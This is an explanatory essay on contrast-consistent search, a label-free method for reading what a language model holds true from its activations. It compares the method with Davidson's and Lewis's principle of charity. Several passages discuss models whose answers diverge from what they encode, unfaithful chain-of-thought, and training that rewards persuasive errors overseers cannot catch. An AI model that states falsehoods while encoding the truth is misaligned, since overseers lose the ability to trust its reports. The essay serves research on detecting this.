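# Finding a language model's beliefs by assuming they are coherent: contrast-consistent search and the principle of charity

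## Interpreting a speaker from scratch, and reading a language model from the inside

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding out what a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, holds true. Researchers who use CCS look inside the network for a quantity that behaves like a consistent thinker's opinions, in that it is high for "yes" whenever it is low for "no". They do this without relying on the model's replies or on a list of questions with known answers.

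Several decades earlier, philosophers of language had made a related assumption about human speakers, called the principle of charity, to explain how anyone could come to understand a person whose language and beliefs are both unknown. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places current attempts to read the attitudes of AI systems in that tradition. Comparing the principle with CCS specifically goes a step further, and whether the comparison holds up depends on how CCS works in detail.

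### The circle of belief and meaning

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine described a thought experiment called radical translation. A linguist meets people whose language is completely unknown to her, and she has no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a local man says "Gavagai". She writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess, because that is what she would have said in his place, and then tests it. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, she has already worked out that "Evet" means yes and "York" means no. She points at another rabbit, of a different colour, and asks "Gavagai?" He answers "Evet". When she asks again with an owl in view, he answers "York". Her evidence is what he accepts and rejects, and on which occasions.

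In the 1970s, Donald Davidson adapted Quine's example of a linguist translating a foreign language. His version, which he called radical interpretation, is the task of working out what a speaker believes and means with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of their mind. Davidson's interpreter uses her own sentences to state the conditions under which the foreign ones are true, whereas Quine's linguist pairs the foreign sentences with her own.

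The interpreter faces a circular problem almost immediately. Suppose a man says "Es regnet" when it is dry. Perhaps the words mean that it is raining and he is mistaken, or perhaps they mean that it is dry and he is right. If the interpreter knew either what he believed or what he meant, she could infer the other, but she starts with neither. According to Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Davidson called a speaker's acceptance of a sentence a "vector of two forces", belief and meaning. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson concluded that a theory of interpretation must provide the meanings and at least some of the beliefs together.

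His solution starts with holding true, the attitude of accepting a sentence as true, whatever it means. The interpreter can detect this attitude before she understands a word. By watching the man, she can establish that he holds "Es regnet" true when and only when it is raining near him. This gives her a correlation between a string of sounds and the weather. To conclude that "Es regnet" is true in his language if and only if it is raining, she has to assume that he is generally right about the weather around him.

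That supposition is part of the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must take the speaker to be largely coherent and largely right. Charity lets her break the circle by holding the speaker's beliefs fixed, at least provisionally, while she works out what the speaker's words mean. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas stress in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that for Davidson the principle is constitutive of interpretation, so an interpreter cannot choose to do without it.

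An interpreter can learn very little about what a speaker's words mean from one sentence. Snow is white and grass is green, so a theory on which "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green would still pair a true sentence with a true condition. The interpreter can find the mistake only by checking other sentences that contain "Schnee", such as "Das ist Schnee!", said by people pointing at snow (an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*). She is therefore always testing a whole set of assigned meanings at once.

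### Coherence and correspondence

In his later work, Davidson split charity into two principles. Coherence requires the attributed beliefs to fit together logically, and correspondence requires them to be mostly true in the interpreter's view. The two principles have different justifications, and Ludwig thinks one justification is much better than the other.

The case for coherence rests on what it is to have a belief. We wouldn't say a woman believes there is a gun in the desk drawer unless she also believed that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and have space in them, and many other such things. Ludwig considers a creature whose attitudes gradually become more incoherent. The more incoherent they become, the less clear it is that there is an agent to interpret.

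The principle demands coherence on the whole, which leaves room for plenty of error. In a well-known experiment, people see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. Many turn over the E and the 5, but they should turn over the E and the 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would refute the rule and nothing behind the 5 could. Some psychologists concluded from results like this that people are not rational. Ludwig replies that the experimenters can identify the mistake only because they already assume that their subjects understood the task and are responding to it in a largely reasonable way.

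Correspondence is harder to defend. Ludwig finds three versions of it in Davidson and prefers the one that says a speaker's beliefs are largely true, especially those that respond to his surroundings. This version lets the interpreter treat whatever regularly prompts a belief as what the belief is about. Davidson argued that language is public by nature, so it must be possible to interpret any speaker from public evidence, and that this would be impossible if speakers were not mostly right. Ludwig objects that the public nature of language requires only that people with mostly true and similar beliefs, and languages of similar range, could understand one another.

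He adds that ordinary interpreters can do without the principle, because they know what human beings are like and can guess from their own case what another person is probably thinking. Such guesses are much less reliable for a language model, which has no human body and did not grow up among the objects it writes about.

Coherent beliefs need not correspond to the world. Philosophers have long accepted that a person could reason perfectly while Descartes's evil demon deceives him about everything around him. His beliefs would fit together, but most of his beliefs about his surroundings would be false.

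A variation on Quine's scene illustrates the gap. Suppose the linguist knows the native's words for "rabbit", "owl" and "not", but not which of "Evet" and "York" means yes. A rabbit sits in plain view and there is no owl. She asks him four questions.

| Question | His answer | What he believes if "Evet" means yes | What he believes if "Evet" means no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a rabbit? | Evet | There is a rabbit | There is no rabbit |
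| Is there no rabbit? | York | There is a rabbit | There is no rabbit |
| Is there an owl? | York | There is no owl | There is an owl |
| Is there no owl? | Evet | There is no owl | There is an owl |

Both readings describe a coherent man, as he never accepts or rejects both a sentence and its denial. More questions of this sort will not help us choose between the readings, and neither will longer sentences. Suppose he has a connective for joining two sentences, and he answers "Evet" to the result exactly when he answers "Evet" to both parts. The first reading translates the connective as "and". The second translates it as "or", because a consistent person denies an "or" sentence exactly when he denies both its parts. The reversal therefore preserves the logical relations. Correspondence settles the matter, since the first reading makes him right all four times about things in front of his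 eyes and the second makes him wrong all four times.

### What remains undetermined

Indeterminacy of interpretation is the thesis that more than one interpretation will remain even when the interpreter has all possible evidence and has fully applied charity. Rawling notes that there may be infinitely many, and they can differ in both the beliefs and the meanings they attribute.

Quine's example was that "gavagai" might refer to undetached parts of rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts, so every observation that supports "rabbit" supports "rabbit-part" equally. Pointing to the ear and then the foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't settle the question, because the linguist must first translate the speaker's expression for "is the same as". If that expression actually means "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker who uses "gavagai"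 to mean "rabbit-part" will also answer yes.

Davidson gave an example in which one change in interpretation cancels another. If "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, then "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true.

In another of his cases, the adjustment changes which beliefs the interpreter attributes to the speaker. A woman calls emeralds "blue". Her interpreter can decide that she means green and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong. Either choice works if the interpreter applies it consistently and adjusts the rest of the interpretation to fit.

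Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about correct translation. Davidson was less troubled, and compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without making anyone doubt that temperatures exist. The comparison is persuasive for the example of Rome and its southern neighbour, where the two schemes always agree about which sentences are true. It is less persuasive for the two readings of "Evet", which disagree about whether the man thinks there is a rabbit. Only this second kind of indeterminacy would badly mislead someone who wants to know what a speaker believes.

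### Lewis's Karl

The philosopher David Lewis answered Davidson with a version of the problem that gives the interpreter far more information. *Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and how these facts depend on one another. The problem is to work out from these facts what Karl believes and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean.

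Lewis did not intend this as a practical procedure. He wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and how far. His answer was that they do so through the principles of our common-sense theory of persons, of which he listed six:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to spell this out in decision theory, so that Karl's actual behaviour is the option with the highest expected utility given the attitudes we ascribe to him.
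- Truthfulness: his attitudes fit a convention, shared with the people he talks to, of uttering sentences only when they are true.
- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules yields the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires stay the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

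Lewis's principle of charity allows Karl to disagree with us, as long as some common way of learning from evidence would lead to roughly our beliefs given our history and roughly his beliefs given his. If his upbringing and evidence would have led us into an error, we should ascribe that error to him. This is a more plausible standard than requiring true beliefs for a system that learns from a vast amount of human writing, including its mistakes.

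Lewis also reversed the order of Davidson's method, which starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. He preferred to determine Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does and everything that has happened to him, and then work out his language. He complained that the method he drew from Davidson relied too heavily on belief as expressed in speech.

He allowed for less indeterminacy than Quine or Davidson did. He accepted that a language might have several good grammars, and that several compromises might be reasonable when no solution fits the principles perfectly. But if anyone proved that two quite different solutions could each fit perfectly, he would take this as proof that some constraints were still missing.

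Lewis later added the principle that, among interpretations that fit equally well, we should prefer the one on which words pick out more natural properties, so that "green" means green rather than green until a certain date and blue from then on. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, also considers the possibility that several interpretations tie for best. If they do, the attitudes of Karl, the speaker being interpreted, are indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict.

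In the same postscripts, Lewis gives the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. One of its hardware states counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of its causal role in how the calculator works. Someone who knew the circuits could therefore interpret the state without waiting for the number to appear on the display.

Lewis's version suits a machine better than Davidson's because, as Chalmers observes, Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to work with, while Lewis's may also use the inner mechanism. Chalmers describes a computational form of the project, in which the interpreter works out a network's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with the relevant facts about its environment. Nobody knows a human brain in that detail, so the exercise remains imaginary for Karl, Lewis's human subject.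 Researchers do have nearly all of this information for an artificial network, but they lack an agreed theory for deriving attitudes from the computational facts, and Chalmers acknowledges that no complete theory exists.

Whether a language model has beliefs in the full sense is a separate dispute. Chalmers avoids it by speaking of generalized attitudes, which do not require a mind. He suggests that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. In this weaker sense, we can ask what a model holds true without first deciding whether it has a mind.

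### Activations, directions and probes

A language model breaks a text into short pieces, called tokens, and passes them through a series of layers. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, which researchers treat as a vector. Chalmers estimates that each list contains more than 10,000 numbers in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model whose exact dimensions are unpublished.

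Activations change with every input, whereas the weights, which determine how each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, stay fixed after training. Chalmers links this difference to one between two kinds of belief, standing beliefs and active judgements. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and a network would store a standing belief like this in its weights. Anyone who reads activations is looking for active judgements, which would appear there while the network processes an input.

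A vector of 10,000 numbers is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular mixture of the numbers. Write the activations as *h* and the direction as a vector *w* of the same length. To see how far the activations lie along the direction, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Some directions correspond to recognisable concepts. Chalmers discusses one in Claude 3 Sonnet along which activation is high when the text or picture is about the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified activity along this direction, the model kept bringing up the bridge. The match is imperfect, since other bridges can also produce high activation along it.

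A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property off the activations. The simplest kind takes a direction *w* and a constant *b* and turns the score into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. To train a probe for truth in the ordinary way, a researcher collects many statements, labels each as true or false, records the activations each produces, and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels.

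The labels determine both the direction and which end of it stands for "true". If the researcher reversed the signs of *w* and *b*, every probability *p* would become 1 − *p*, and the probe would swap true and false. Without labels to settle which version is right, the researcher is like a linguist who cannot tell whether "Evet" or "Yok" means yes.

Probes can recover whole propositions. In a study that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to detect from its activations which pieces were on which squares, such as whether there was a black tile on e4. A probe's success does not by itself show that the network uses the information, because correlations are easy to find among so many numbers. So researchers also changed the activations to those for a white tile on e4, and the network then made moves that suited a white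 tile there. Chalmers regards this as a stronger case that the network represents the board.

### When the output and the activations come apart

If a model's answers reliably showed what it holds true, asking it would be simpler than all this. According to Lewis's manifestation principle, beliefs normally show in speech, and this mostly holds for people. There is less reason to expect it of a language model. A model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a confused or dishonest passage is also confused or dishonest. If further training rewards answers that human raters like, it also rewards persuasive errors that the raters cannot distinguish from truths. Latent knowledge is the usual term for information about the world that a model encodes, whether or not its output states it.

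Getting the model to show its reasoning does not remove the difficulty. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Chalmers points to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues which suggests that these chains often contain false claims about why the model answered as it did. They are also likely to leave out a great deal.

A probe bypasses the model's output, but training it requires labels, so somebody has to know the truth. In Othello, anyone can get the labels by looking at the board. Chalmers notes that the truth is much harder to determine outside such artificial domains, and it may be impossible to determine in the cases that matter most for supervising AI.

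Suppose a model reviews a very large program, and its activations encode the fact that one function would let an intruder in. The human reviewers have missed the flaw, so they label "This program is secure" as true. A probe that learned to match their labels perfectly would also wrongly classify the statement as true.

Restricting the labels to programs that the reviewers can judge with confidence does not obviously solve this. Those programs are secure exactly when a competent reviewer would conclude that they are. The network might encode security, the reviewer's conclusion, or both, and the labels fit either property equally well, much as the same observations of the native fit both rabbits and rabbit-parts. The two properties differ only on the hard programs, which have no labels. A probe trained on the easy programs may have found security, but its score on them is no evidence that it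 found security rather than the reviewer's conclusion.

AI safety researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of finding out what a model encodes about a question when its overseers cannot check the answer. The overseers still know that exactly one of the statements "This program is secure" and "This program is not secure" is true.

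## How contrast-consistent search works, and where it resembles charity

CCS starts from the one thing the overseers still know, that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, argued that few properties other than truth are likely to have this logical structure in a language model. If they are right, a researcher can search the model's activations for a property with this structure and recognise it without labels.

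CCS can only succeed if the model's activations already contain information about whether a statement is true. Burns and colleagues assume that an ordinary probe, trained with labels on the same activations, would reach high accuracy. This requires the model to be able to judge whether a statement is true, and to do so while processing the text. They admit that it is unclear when these conditions hold. CCS trains only the probe and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

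### Contrast pairs and the problem of the last word

The researcher starts with a set of yes-no questions and writes each one twice, once with each answer. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) gives the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes." and "Are cats mammals? No." as an example. Any two answers that exclude each other will work, so a pair about a film review can end in "Positive" and "Negative". Because a model's behaviour can change with the phrasing, Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 wordings for each dataset.

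Next she runs both texts through the model and records the activations at the last token, *h*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *h*⁻ for the "No" text. Burns and colleagues usually read them from the model's last layer.

These two vectors differ in at least two ways. One comes from a true text and the other from a false one, which is the difference the researcher wants to detect. But one text also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and the model certainly encodes that. A probe that detected only the last word would give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0. Its outputs would be consistent across each pair, but it would answer "yes" to every question.

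To prevent this, the researcher subtracts the mean of all the "Yes" activations, μ⁺, from each "Yes" activation, and the mean of all the "No" activations, μ⁻, from each "No" activation. Suppose, for example, that each text has a single activation. Its value is 5 for a text ending in "Yes" and −5 for a text ending in "No", plus 1 if the text is true and minus 1 if it is false.

| Text | True? | Activation | Mean of its half | After subtraction |
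|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes. | True | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No. | False | −6 | −5 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes. | False | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No. | True | −4 | −5 | 1 |

Before the subtraction, the last word accounts for most of the variation in the four numbers, and afterwards they vary only with truth. The researcher has to subtract each half's mean separately, because the mean of all four numbers is 0 and subtracting it would change nothing. Burns and colleagues also rescale each half, but they say this matters less.

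The subtraction removes whatever all the "Yes" texts have in common, which could include truth. If the right answer to every question were "yes", each "Yes" activation in the example would be 6, the mean would also be 6, and the subtraction would leave only zeros. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the right answers in each dataset. Someone with no labels at all could not check the balance and would have to choose questions they expected to divide fairly evenly.

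### The two losses

The probe is an ordinary linear one, applied to the activations after subtraction:

p⁺ = σ(w · (h⁺ − μ⁺) + b)

p⁻ = σ(w · (h⁻ − μ⁻) + b)

p⁺ is supposed to be the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻ the probability that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimize a quantity called the loss. In an ordinary probe the loss measures the distance between the outputs and the labels. CCS replaces the labels with two conditions on the outputs.

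The consistency loss is low when the two probabilities add up to about 1:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

On its own, this condition has a useless solution. A probe that gives 0.5 to every text satisfies it perfectly and tells the researcher nothing. So Burns and colleagues add a confidence loss, which is low when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0:

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

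The confidence loss also has a useless solution. It falls to zero if the probe gives every text a probability of 0, rejecting both answers to every question. The consistency loss rules this out because 0 and 0 do not add up to 1. The full loss for a pair is the sum of the two terms, and training minimises its average over all pairs.

If a pair has a p⁺ of 0.9 and a p⁻ of 0.2, the probabilities add up to 1.1. That is 0.1 more than 1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The table compares this pair with others. The last column gives the averaged prediction, the probability of "yes" that the researcher finally uses.

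| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a probe gives both halves of a pair the same probability *p*, the total loss is (2p − 1)² + p². Its minimum is 0.2, at p = 0.4. An average loss below 0.2 therefore means that the probe distinguishes "Yes" from "No" texts in at least some pairs, though it could do so for reasons unrelated to truth.

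The consistency loss is zero when the two halves of a pair have opposite scores, such as 2 and −2, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The confidence loss then shrinks as these scores move apart. Fry and colleagues describe training as a compromise between spreading the halves of each pair along the direction *w* and keeping their midpoints near zero. They tested this description with a simpler loss that contained only those two quantities. With a suitable balance between them, the directions it produced had an average cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the CCS directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That is far higher than chance would produce in a thousand dimensions. Separate runs of CCS had an average similarity of only 0.78 with one another, so CCS finds different directions even when the model and the data stay the same.

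To handle this variation between runs, Burns and colleagues trained ten probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss. For models made of two parts, an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the reply, they also used the loss to help choose which part to probe. Neither choice required labels. For most datasets, they trained on 600 questions and kept 400 for testing.

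### From two probabilities to one answer

After training, the researcher has two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes". One is p⁺ and the other is 1 − p⁻. They seldom agree exactly, because training reduces the consistency loss without forcing it to zero, so she takes their average:

prediction = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For the worked pair, the prediction is ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. She answers "yes" if it is above 0.5 and "no" if it is below.

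Fry and colleagues point out that this rule is simpler than it looks. The average is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Since σ always rises with the score, this happens exactly when the "Yes" text has the higher score. The constant *b* appears in both scores and cancels out, which leaves (with *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ now standing for the activations after subtraction):

answer "yes" if w · (h⁺ − h⁻) > 0

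So the answer depends only on the difference between the two activations. In T5-base, a small language model, Fry and colleagues found true and false texts on both sides of the boundary where the probe's output is 0.5. The probe therefore does not always work by separating a cluster of true texts from a cluster of false ones.

CCS can therefore return a confident-looking probability for each text while only comparing the two. If p⁺ were 0.9 and p⁻ were 0.8, the probe would have assigned a high probability to both "Cats are mammals" and its denial, yet the averaged prediction would be 0.55 and the answer "yes". The probability for a single sentence is thus much less reliable than the probe's comparison of which of two sentences is more likely to be true.

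Fry and colleagues also advise against treating the outputs as probabilities. They ran CCS on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, with a dataset of yes-no questions called BoolQ. The encoder probe's outputs suggested much greater confidence than the decoder probe's, but the encoder probe was right 52 percent of the time and the decoder probe 98 percent. Confidence, one of the two things the loss measures, was therefore not a guide to accuracy in this case.

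### Which end means yes?

As the last two rows of the loss table show, a probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 has a loss of zero, and so does a probe that does the opposite. Both terms of the loss treat p⁺ and p⁻ alike, so swapping the two numbers changes neither term. If a probe is perfectly consistent, reversing the signs of *w* and *b* swaps them for every pair. The resulting probe gives the opposite answer to every question and has the same loss.

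For an imperfect probe, the match is only approximate. Reversing the signs in the worked example turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, but the confidence loss, which depends only on the smaller probability, drops from 0.04 to 0.01. This difference comes from the formula, not from which answers are true, and some later analyses remove it by making the loss symmetric.

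The sign ambiguity is the "Evet" problem again, which we settled by correspondence in the native's case. Burns and colleagues propose a way to resolve it without using facts about the world. Suppose the probe has sorted statements into two groups, with "Cats are mammals" in one and "22 + 59 = 237" in the other. If the sorting is right, one of these statements is true and the other false, but we don't know which. Joining them with "and" gives a statement that must be false, because one of its parts is. The group it falls into is therefore the group of false statements. Joining them with "or" gives a second check, because that statement must be true.

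This works because the researcher writes the word "and" herself and knows what it means, whereas the native's connective was unknown and so fit both readings. If the probe's "true" group is really the false one, "and" will appear to behave like "or", and she can see that something has gone wrong.

The method assumes that the model can evaluate conjunctions and that the probe still works on them, although training on simple questions guarantees neither. Burns and colleagues say it could be done in principle. In their evaluations, they computed the accuracy on each test set with each end taken to mean "yes" and reported the higher result, so the choice of end depended on the test labels.

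Choosing the better of the two labellings uses only one bit of information per test set, but it raises the measured accuracy, and no method scored this way can fall below 50 percent. Fry and colleagues included random directions as a baseline, and these averaged about 64 percent across their models and datasets. A direction and its opposite give opposite answers, so random directions would average 50 percent without this choice, and the other 14 points must come almost entirely from it. CCS accuracies need to be compared with a baseline like this one, including those behind the modest average gain that Burns and colleagues report over simply asking the model.

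### Who has compared CCS with charity?

Burns and colleagues present CCS as a machine-learning technique. They motivate it by the structure of truth, and neither their argument nor their references mention Davidson, Quine or the principle of charity. Chalmers discusses both radical interpretation and probes in one paper, but the probes he considers must be trained on known answers.

Among philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) come closest to comparing CCS with the principle of charity, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They propose conditions that something inside a language model should meet before we call it a belief, including coherence and accuracy, and they explicitly connect accuracy with charity. They also note that Davidson and Lewis made coherence a precondition for attributing any beliefs at all, and they describe CCS as using a version of coherence as its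 main stand-in for belief. Those remarks provide most of what a comparison needs, but Herrmann and Levinstein do not compare CCS and charity directly, and a search found no one who does. The part-by-part comparison below is therefore an interpretation of the method that its inventors may not share.

### The unknown is a different one

Davidson's interpreter knows which sentences a speaker holds true and has to find out what they mean. With CCS, the researcher writes the sentences in English and assumes she knows what they mean, but she has to find out which property of the activations, if any, amounts to holding them true. If she finds that property, she can infer the model's beliefs, because a speaker who holds "Cats are mammals" true and means by it that cats are mammals believes that cats are mammals.

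Quine's field trip would match her situation better if the linguist already spoke the native's language, but the native had taken a vow of silence and would not nod or shake his head. The linguist can read sentences to him while instruments record his pulse, breathing and the tension in thousands of muscles. She knows that he cannot sensibly accept both a sentence and its denial, so she looks for a combination of the readings that goes up for one and down for the other, whatever the subject, and hopes that it measures his agreement.

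This linguist was given the meanings at the start, so she never has to work out beliefs and meanings from each other. Unlike Davidson's interpreter, though, she has to find the attitude of holding true among the thousands of quantities shown on the silent man's instruments, and she can identify it only by the pattern it makes.

The assumption about meaning is also open to question. Chalmers thinks language models arguably inherit the meanings of their words from the human language they use, and that they can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language. But he calls it a tricky question whether their attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. If they were mainly about words, a probe might find something coherent about what people write about cats, and a researcher who took the meaning for granted would report it as a belief about cats.

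### Coherence, one pair at a time

Contrast-consistent search most resembles charity in its loss. The consistency term requires the probabilities of a text and its opposite to add up to 1, as a coherent thinker's must. Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence term as the law of excluded middle, according to which every statement is either true or false. Together, the two terms restrict the candidates to those on which the subject makes logical sense, as the assumption of coherence does for an interpreter.

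The confidence term requires more than coherence. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even or an odd number of stars, an example from Herrmann and Levinstein. A sensible person gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, which is coherent. The CCS loss for that pair would be 0.25, and the probe could reduce it to zero by giving one answer a probability of 1 and the other 0. One of the answers is true by the law of excluded middle, but a rational thinker need not have an opinion about which, and an interpreter applying charity would not expect her speaker to have one.

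In another respect, the method requires much less coherence than charity does. Each term in the loss concerns a single contrast pair, so the loss doesn't penalize contradictions between answers to different questions. A probe's answers could imply that all mammals are warm-blooded, that cats are mammals and that cats are not warm-blooded, and its loss could still be zero because it answered each question consistently. An interpreter who found these three opinions in a speaker would suspect that she had misunderstood him.

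Davidson considers this wider coherence essential, as in the case of the gun in the drawer. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* applies the same idea to language models, requiring that beliefs fit together "in characterizing a unified picture of the world". Herrmann and Levinstein want a measure of belief to give the same result when a sentence is rephrased without changing its meaning, and to work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The CCS loss imposes neither requirement. Burns and colleagues report that CCS sometimes does well after training on a single contrast pair, whereas an interpreter could do almost nothing with a single sentence.

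The questions are not completely independent in CCS, because it uses the same direction *w* for all of them. A probe can't use one property for questions about animals and an unrelated one for sums. This is like requiring the linguist to use the same combination of muscle readings for every sentence. It restricts how the silent man's opinions are measured, but not how his opinions about cats relate to his opinions about mammals.

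Davidson and CCS also use coherence differently. Davidson argues that coherence is necessary for belief, but a researcher using CCS needs roughly the converse, because she finds a coherent property and infers that it is what the model holds true. Davidson's argument does not support this inference, and he did not need it, because his interpreter already knew which attitude she was looking at. Burns and colleagues rely instead on the empirical conjecture that few other features of a model satisfy the same conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein think there are too many such features for coherence alone to identify belief. This dispute is about what language models contain, and philosophical arguments about the nature of belief will not resolve it.

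A smaller problem is that a model's opinions may be inconsistent. A statement and its negation must have opposite truth values, but a model might easily lean towards "yes" on both a question and its negation. Charity allows for this by requiring coherence only on the whole. CCS also allows for it, in a way, since training only makes the average loss small. But where the model is inconsistent, training favours a direction that makes it look more consistent than it is.

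### Correspondence has no counterpart

The loss doesn't depend on whether the probe's answers are true. A probe that classified "cats are reptiles" and "22 + 59 = 237" as true would have a loss of zero as long as it classified the opposite answers as false.

Burns and colleagues give a reason to expect that a model's internal judgements will be largely true. They say that truth is useful for many tasks, so training can lead a model to represent it. This expectation makes CCS worth trying, but CCS does not use it to choose a direction. Davidson's interpreter, by contrast, uses correspondence at every step to decide between interpretations.

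They had a strong motive for leaving out correspondence, because an interpreter must know the facts to apply it. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that when we begin interpreting a foreigner, we assume she is right about whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, but not about monetary policy or quantum computing. Their accuracy condition for language models has the same limit, so it cannot use sentences like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". We can check coherence, however, without knowing the facts. For example, we can check whether a model's answers about the number of stars are consistent without counting the stars, and whether its answers about a program's security are consistent even if no reviewer can judge that security.

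In their experiments, though, Burns and colleagues used labels to balance the datasets, to decide which group of answers meant "yes" and to measure how often the probe was right. For the insecure program there would be no labels. The conjunction test might still settle which group meant "yes". A researcher would then have a consistent set of answers about programs that nobody can check, and her only reason to think the model holds those answers true would be the conjecture about rival features.

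## The case that coherence is enough to find what a model believes

How many features inside a language model share truth's logical consistency depends on what the model learns. Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, has defended at length the conjecture that few do. He believes that a model learning to predict text comes to represent whether its input is true, and that the logical properties of truth make this representation recognisable without labels.

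### Why a text predictor would represent truth

A language model learns whatever helps it predict the next word. Models learn to represent the sentiment of a text, for example, because a reviewer who starts by complaining will probably go on complaining. Burns expects truth to be useful in the same way. A writer who has several facts right will probably get the next one right too, so a model can predict better if it represents how accurate the text has been so far.

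Burns applies this to facts that no human knows. A future model might be much better informed than any person. He predicts that if it is given a series of extremely hard questions, each followed by the correct answer, it will also answer the next question correctly, provided it has the knowledge. To continue the series in this way, it has to detect that the earlier answers were correct. Estimating what people would say about them would not help, because people would not know whether they were correct.

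This would be of little use to a researcher if the model encoded truth in a very complicated form. Burns points out that networks often represent high-level properties simply, sometimes as a single direction, and he expects the same of truth. He is extrapolating from properties humans can judge for themselves, such as sentiment, to truths they can't judge.

A probe for most properties of a text would have a high CCS loss, because both halves of a contrast pair share those properties. Both halves of "Are cats mammals?", for example, are short, in English and about animals, so a probe for any of these properties would give the two halves nearly the same probability, and its loss could not fall much below 0.2. The halves end in different words, but this difference is the same for every pair, and subtracting the means is supposed to remove it. For a probe to have a low loss, its property must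 therefore belong to only one half of each pair, and to the "Yes" half for some questions and the "No" half for others. Truth behaves like this, and it is hard to think of many other useful properties that do.

One property that passes the consistency test is "what a human would say is true". Burns accepts this, and calls all the properties that pass "truth-like features". Theorems show that far more arbitrary properties can pass too, but his claim is about the properties that a trained model consistently represents because they help it predict text.

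### Why leave out the labels?

Burns wants a way to make models honest that will still work when they know more than we do. Human feedback becomes unreliable once people can't check the answers. Its success on easier questions is weak evidence about how well it will work on questions people can't check, because that success relied on people knowing the answers.

CCS doesn't rely on people knowing the answers, so questions that nobody can answer aren't necessarily a different kind of case for it. Researchers can test CCS on questions they can answer, using the answers only to score it, and Burns thinks success on these may be evidence about how well it works on questions they can't answer. This is his main reason for preferring unsupervised methods, and it would hold even if a probe trained on labelled data did better on every existing test.

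*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), a later analysis of CCS, mentions the related advantage that CCS does not assume a model agrees with the people who wrote the labels. If a model is wrong about something, an ordinary probe learns from labels that contradict the model's belief. CCS could in principle find the mistaken belief, which is what an interpreter wants.

Burns uses "unsupervised" to mean using only a model's activations, without labels or the model's ordinary replies. He excludes the replies, even though they need no labels, because they come from training on human writing and tend to repeat what people would say.

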